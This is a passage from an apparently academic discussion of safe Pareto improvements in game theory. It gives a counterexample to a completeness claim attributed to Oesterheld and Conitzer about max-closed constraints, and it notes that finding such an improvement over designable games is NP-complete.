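Oesterheld and Conitzer claim something stronger, that the rules find every safe improvement without such suppositions. Their proof needs the lower outcomes of two allowed pairs to be compatible, which max-closedness does not guarantee, and a small example shows that the claim is false:

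- X and Y each have a high and a low outcome, and Z and W each have outcomes 1, 2 and 3.
- If X's outcome is low, Z and W must each result in 1 or 2.
- If Y's outcome is low, Z and W must each result in 1 or 3.
- Z and W cannot both result in 1.

All these correspondences are max-closed. X and Y cannot both have low outcomes, because Z and W would then both have to result in 1. But the rules cannot derive this, because no three of the games conflict. Assuming that both outcomes are low does lead to a contradiction, so the problem is still easy to solve.

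The two usual assumptions about play are max-closed, so a principal who relies on them can compare a list of games quickly. But if she can give the players' representatives any utility functions and forbid some of their actions, she has infinitely many games to choose from, and deciding whether any of them is a safe Pareto improvement that really changes the game is NP-complete.
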